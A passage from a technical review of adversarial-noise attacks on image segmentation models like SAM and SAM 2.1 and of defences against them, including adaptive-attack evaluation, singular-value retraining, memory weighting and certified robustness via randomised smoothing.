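Long and colleagues train Robust SAM on some images from a fixed set of attacked images and test it on others. They do not describe recomputing the attack against the defended model, so their results show that Robust SAM resists noise made for a different set of weights.

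An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete and uses everything the attacker knows about it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on broken defences for classifiers, argues that anyone who proposes a defence must attempt such an attack on it. It also recommends scoring each image under whichever attack is most effective against it. On SA-1B, Robust SAM's score by that standard could be no higher than the 36.0% it got under CPA alone, and would be lower if some images resisted CPA but not the other two attacks.

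Recomputing the noise for the defended model would take little extra work. The final convolutions can be treated as one matrix, W before the defence and W′ after it. J_h is the Jacobian of the transformer that feeds them. If v is the direction the attacker wants to push the embedding, the most damaging small pixel change has the sign of J_hᵀWᵀv for the original model and J_hᵀW′ᵀv for the defended one. The old noise follows the first expression, but an attacker with the new weights can compute the second just as easily. Both expressions share the same J_h, which accounts for most of the encoder's sensitivity.

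Results from other models give reason to expect a large difference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), Croce, Singh and Hein studied segmentation models that assign every pixel a class. They found that existing attacks severely overestimated robustness and that earlier adversarially trained models had little or none. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023), Halmosi and Jelasity reached the same conclusion about several published models, using attacks with many iterations, some of which targeted internal features.

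Both segmentation papers also report training methods that produced more robust models. Croce and colleagues started from image encoders that already resisted attacks on classification, which cut training time by up to a factor of six. Halmosi and Jelasity found that models had to be trained only on attacked images to gain any robustness, which somewhat reduced their accuracy. Standard adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues practised it, recomputes the noise at every step, so the model can't just learn to ignore one fixed set of patterns.

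Noise computed before a thief switches to Robust SAM is still the right test for photographs protected by such noise, because their owners can't recompute it after the switch.

### The retest on SAM 2.1

In November 2026, Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted the defence to SAM 2.1-L. They decomposed the convolution weights in the last block of the image encoder and trained only the singular values, using CPA noise on 5,000 videos from SA-V, the training set released with SAM 2. They trained one model for noise in every frame and another for noise in only the first, with the same budgets as in their distractor-based attack, 8/255 and 4/255. They then recomputed the attack against each defended model.

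They also tried a defence that acts on SAM 2's memory and needs no training. It borrows from SAM2Long, a version of SAM 2 for long videos, and ranks the stored memories by how confident the model was that the object was visible. With N + 1 memories in order from least to most confident, memory i gets the weight

wᵢ = 0.75 + 0.5 · (i − 1)/N

The defence multiplies each memory's key vectors by this weight before memory attention compares them with the current frame. If two memories match the frame equally well, with an attention score of 2 each, weights of 0.75 and 1.25 change the scores to 1.5 and 2.5. The more confident memory then has e¹, or about 2.7, times the influence of the other. If the scores are negative, the same weights favour the less confident memory. Confidence is also an imperfect guide because it comes from the model under attack.

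Tracking quality is the overlap score from the earlier tests, and the undefended model scores 0.836 without an attack. Drift and empty masks are again reported as percentages of the frames where the target is visible.

| Defence | Quality, every frame | Quality, first frame only | Drift, every frame | Drift, first frame only | Empty masks, every frame | Empty masks, first frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
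| None | 0.420 | 0.076 | 10.83 | 9.28 | 15.77 | 65.73 |
| Memory weights | 0.476 | 0.101 | 9.52 | 10.55 | 10.33 | 60.21 |
| Singular values | 0.515 | 0.129 | 9.01 | 3.45 | 10.12 | 54.45 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.133 | 8.45 | 4.51 | 10.42 | 55.45 |

When the attack adds noise to every frame, it lowers the tracker's quality by 0.416 points. Retraining the singular values recovers 0.095 points, or 23% of the loss, and using both defences recovers 27%. When the attacker changes only the first frame, retraining recovers 7% of the loss and both defences together recover 7.5%. In each setting, the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two defences partly fix the same failures.

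These figures probably overstate how well the defense works, because the attack ran for only ten steps. Five more steps lowered the undefended tracker's quality by nearly as much as retraining the singular values had raised it.

The defence recovered more in the original experiments. Under CPA, it raised the VOC score from 6.4% to 35.0%, recovering 35% of the loss if the prompts were boxes and 61% if they were clicks. Fixed noise may explain much of the difference, but the retest also changed the model, the task, the training data and the attack. To isolate the effect of recomputing the noise, Gebremedhin and colleagues would also have to test the defended tracker without recomputing it. They report no score for the defended models on clean video, so any loss of performance there is unknown.

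### Averaging features over random noise

A defence that comes with a proof doesn't depend on finding the strongest attack. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, offer a proof for image encoders. The team includes three of GRAT's developers. The method builds on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and combines the model's answers. Here the answers are feature vectors. If f is an encoder whose output has length 1, the smoothed encoder is

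f̂(x) = E[f(x + n)]

where n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value. The guarantee depends on how well the encoder tolerates this noise on the clean picture. Xia and colleagues measure that with a score between 0 and 1:

S(x) = ½ (1 + E[cos(f(x + n), f(x))])

For any attacked picture x′ whose ℓ2 distance from x is at most r, they prove that

cos(f̂(x′), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − r/σ) − 1

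Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Noisy copies of x and noisy copies of x′ form two overlapping clouds. If x′ is close to x compared with σ, the clouds contain nearly the same images with nearly the same probabilities, so no average over one can differ much from the same average over the other, however the attacker chose x′.

Suppose random noise with σ = 0.5 leaves an average similarity of 0.8, so S = 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(S) ≈ 1.28. The guarantee against an attack of size r = 0.25 is then 2Φ(1.28 − 0.5) − 1, or about 0.57. It falls to 0.22 at r = 0.5 and reaches zero at about r = 0.64.

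Better tolerance of random noise therefore gives a better guarantee. Xia and colleagues add a denoiser before the encoder and a small network after it that corrects the noisy features, and train both without changing the encoder. In an earlier version of the paper, these additions raised the average guaranteed similarity for CLIP at r = 0.5 from 0.25 to 0.85.

A program can't average over all possible noise, so it averages over samples instead. Xia and colleagues used 1,000 samples to estimate those guarantees, but only eight in their tests on larger systems, where 1,000 would take too long. Eight samples raised the time per image from 0.53 to 0.89 seconds, and 64 raised it to about four seconds.

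### Certified and measured results

Xia and colleagues certified three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP), all trained to match pictures with text. A classifier on top of the encoder compares the features with one learned vector per class. If the guaranteed similarity is high enough that no other class can win, the prediction is also certified. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, with σ = 0.5 and both additions. The last column shows accuracy under APGD, the optimiser that Croce and Hein used on SAM.

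| Encoder | Clean, before smoothing loss | Certified, r = 0.5 | Certified, r = 1 | Measured, budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.9 | 72.6 | 50.0 | 86.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 97.7 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 91.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 96.6 | 71.3 | 57.3 | 82.4 |

Measured accuracy should exceed certified accuracy, because the certificate covers every possible attack and an experiment tests only a few. Oddly, though, CLIP's measured accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.2% when the attack budget rose 32-fold, from 0.5 to 16. The attack may be failing to find the damaging directions, perhaps because the random samples make its gradients unreliable.

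The whole-system tests used LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them. With a pixel budget of 16/255, the strongest attack cut LLaVA's classification accuracy from 92.4% to 3.8%, and smoothing restored it to 87.2%. At 32/255, accuracy with smoothing was only 35.2%. For captions, the earlier version of the paper reported 87% accuracy under this attack, and the October version reports 65%. A better-informed attacker may account for part of the drop, because the October version specifies that the attacker has full access to the added networks, while the earlier one says only that the attacks are white-box.

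The proof covers none of these results on LLaVA. It applies only to attacks whose ℓ2 norm is within the certified radius, which averaged about 0.8 to 1.1 on ImageNet. Changing every colour value by 1/255 in a 224×224 image, a common input size for CLIP, gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.5. On SAM's much larger input, the same change gives about 7. A certificate with radius 1 would therefore not cover even the weakest noise that Croce and Hein tested. Xia and colleagues list the restriction to ℓ2 attacks as a limitation.

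### Similar features and a wrong mask

Xia and colleagues did not test any segmentation models. Smoothing would suit SAM's design in one respect, because SAM could average the embedding once per image and reuse it for every prompt. At the speed Kim and Hwang measured for ViT-H, eight samples would take a little over two seconds per image. But a guarantee that the embedding stays similar would not guarantee that the mask does.

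SAM's embedding has 4,096 positions, and a small object may occupy only 41 of them. If an attack reversed the features at those positions and left the rest alone, the whole embedding's cosine similarity to the original would still be about 0.98, assuming the feature vectors at all positions have equal length. The object could therefore disappear from the mask while the certificate still held.

A separate guarantee for each position would solve that problem, but the mask could still change. A simple decoder might put a position in the mask if its feature vector is less than 90° from a weight vector. A position at 80° would be in the mask, but a guaranteed similarity of 0.95 allows its feature vector to turn by about 18°, which could move it to 98° and take the position out of the mask. In general, if the cosine between the two vectors is a, the position is safe only if the guaranteed similarity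 exceeds √(1 − a²), which is 0.985 in this case. Positions along an object's outline often have cosines near zero, so they would need guaranteed similarities very close to 1.

The retrieval tests by Xia and colleagues show the effect of such narrow margins. SigLIP 2 had a clean accuracy of 67.7% when picking the right caption from many similar ones, but with σ = 0.25 only 20.6% of its answers were certified at r = 0.25. Their captioning results on LLaVA also show that the system with the higher feature similarity can be the less accurate one. Each similarity compares an encoder's attacked features with its own clean ones, and FARE and TeCoA are adversarially trained versions of the encoder.

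| Encoder | Similarity under attack | Correct captions under attack | Correct captions, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.388 | 1% | 92% |
| Original, smoothed | 0.587 | 65% | 92% |
| FARE | 0.504 | 19% | 85% |
| FARE, smoothed | 0.634 | 43% | 85% |
| TeCoA | 0.674 | 21% | 76% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 0.769 | 39% | 75% |

Smoothing raised both feature similarity and accuracy for each encoder, but similarity is a useful guide to accuracy only when comparing results for the same encoder. Unsmoothed TeCoA has more stable features than the smoothed original encoder, but it gets 21% of the captions right, compared with 65% for the smoothed original. Xia and colleagues suggest that adversarial training shifted TeCoA's features away from those the rest of the system was built to use. Robust SAM could have the same problem because it changes the encoder but keeps SAM's decoder.

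### Certifying the mask itself

Randomised smoothing can also certify the output of a segmentation model directly. It segments many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote on the label of each pixel. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that certifying all the pixels at once takes too many samples, because the chance of even one wrong certificate across the whole image has to stay small. Pixels where the vote is nearly tied are the hardest to certify.

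SegCertify, which *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on, avoids this by abstaining on uncertain pixels. It labels a pixel only if the probability of the most likely label exceeds a threshold τ, and then guarantees that no attack within an ℓ2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) changes that label. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is about 0.17.

For SAM, the two labels would be inside and outside the mask. The program could store the embeddings of 100 noisy copies and run the decoder on all of them for each new prompt. At the speeds Kim and Hwang measured, computing the embeddings would take about half a minute per picture, and decoding them would take less than a second per prompt. Each certificate would hold for only one prompt, and the pixels without a label would probably lie mostly along the outline. The certificate would also guarantee only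 that the mask is stable, so a mask that was wrong on the clean picture would stay wrong.
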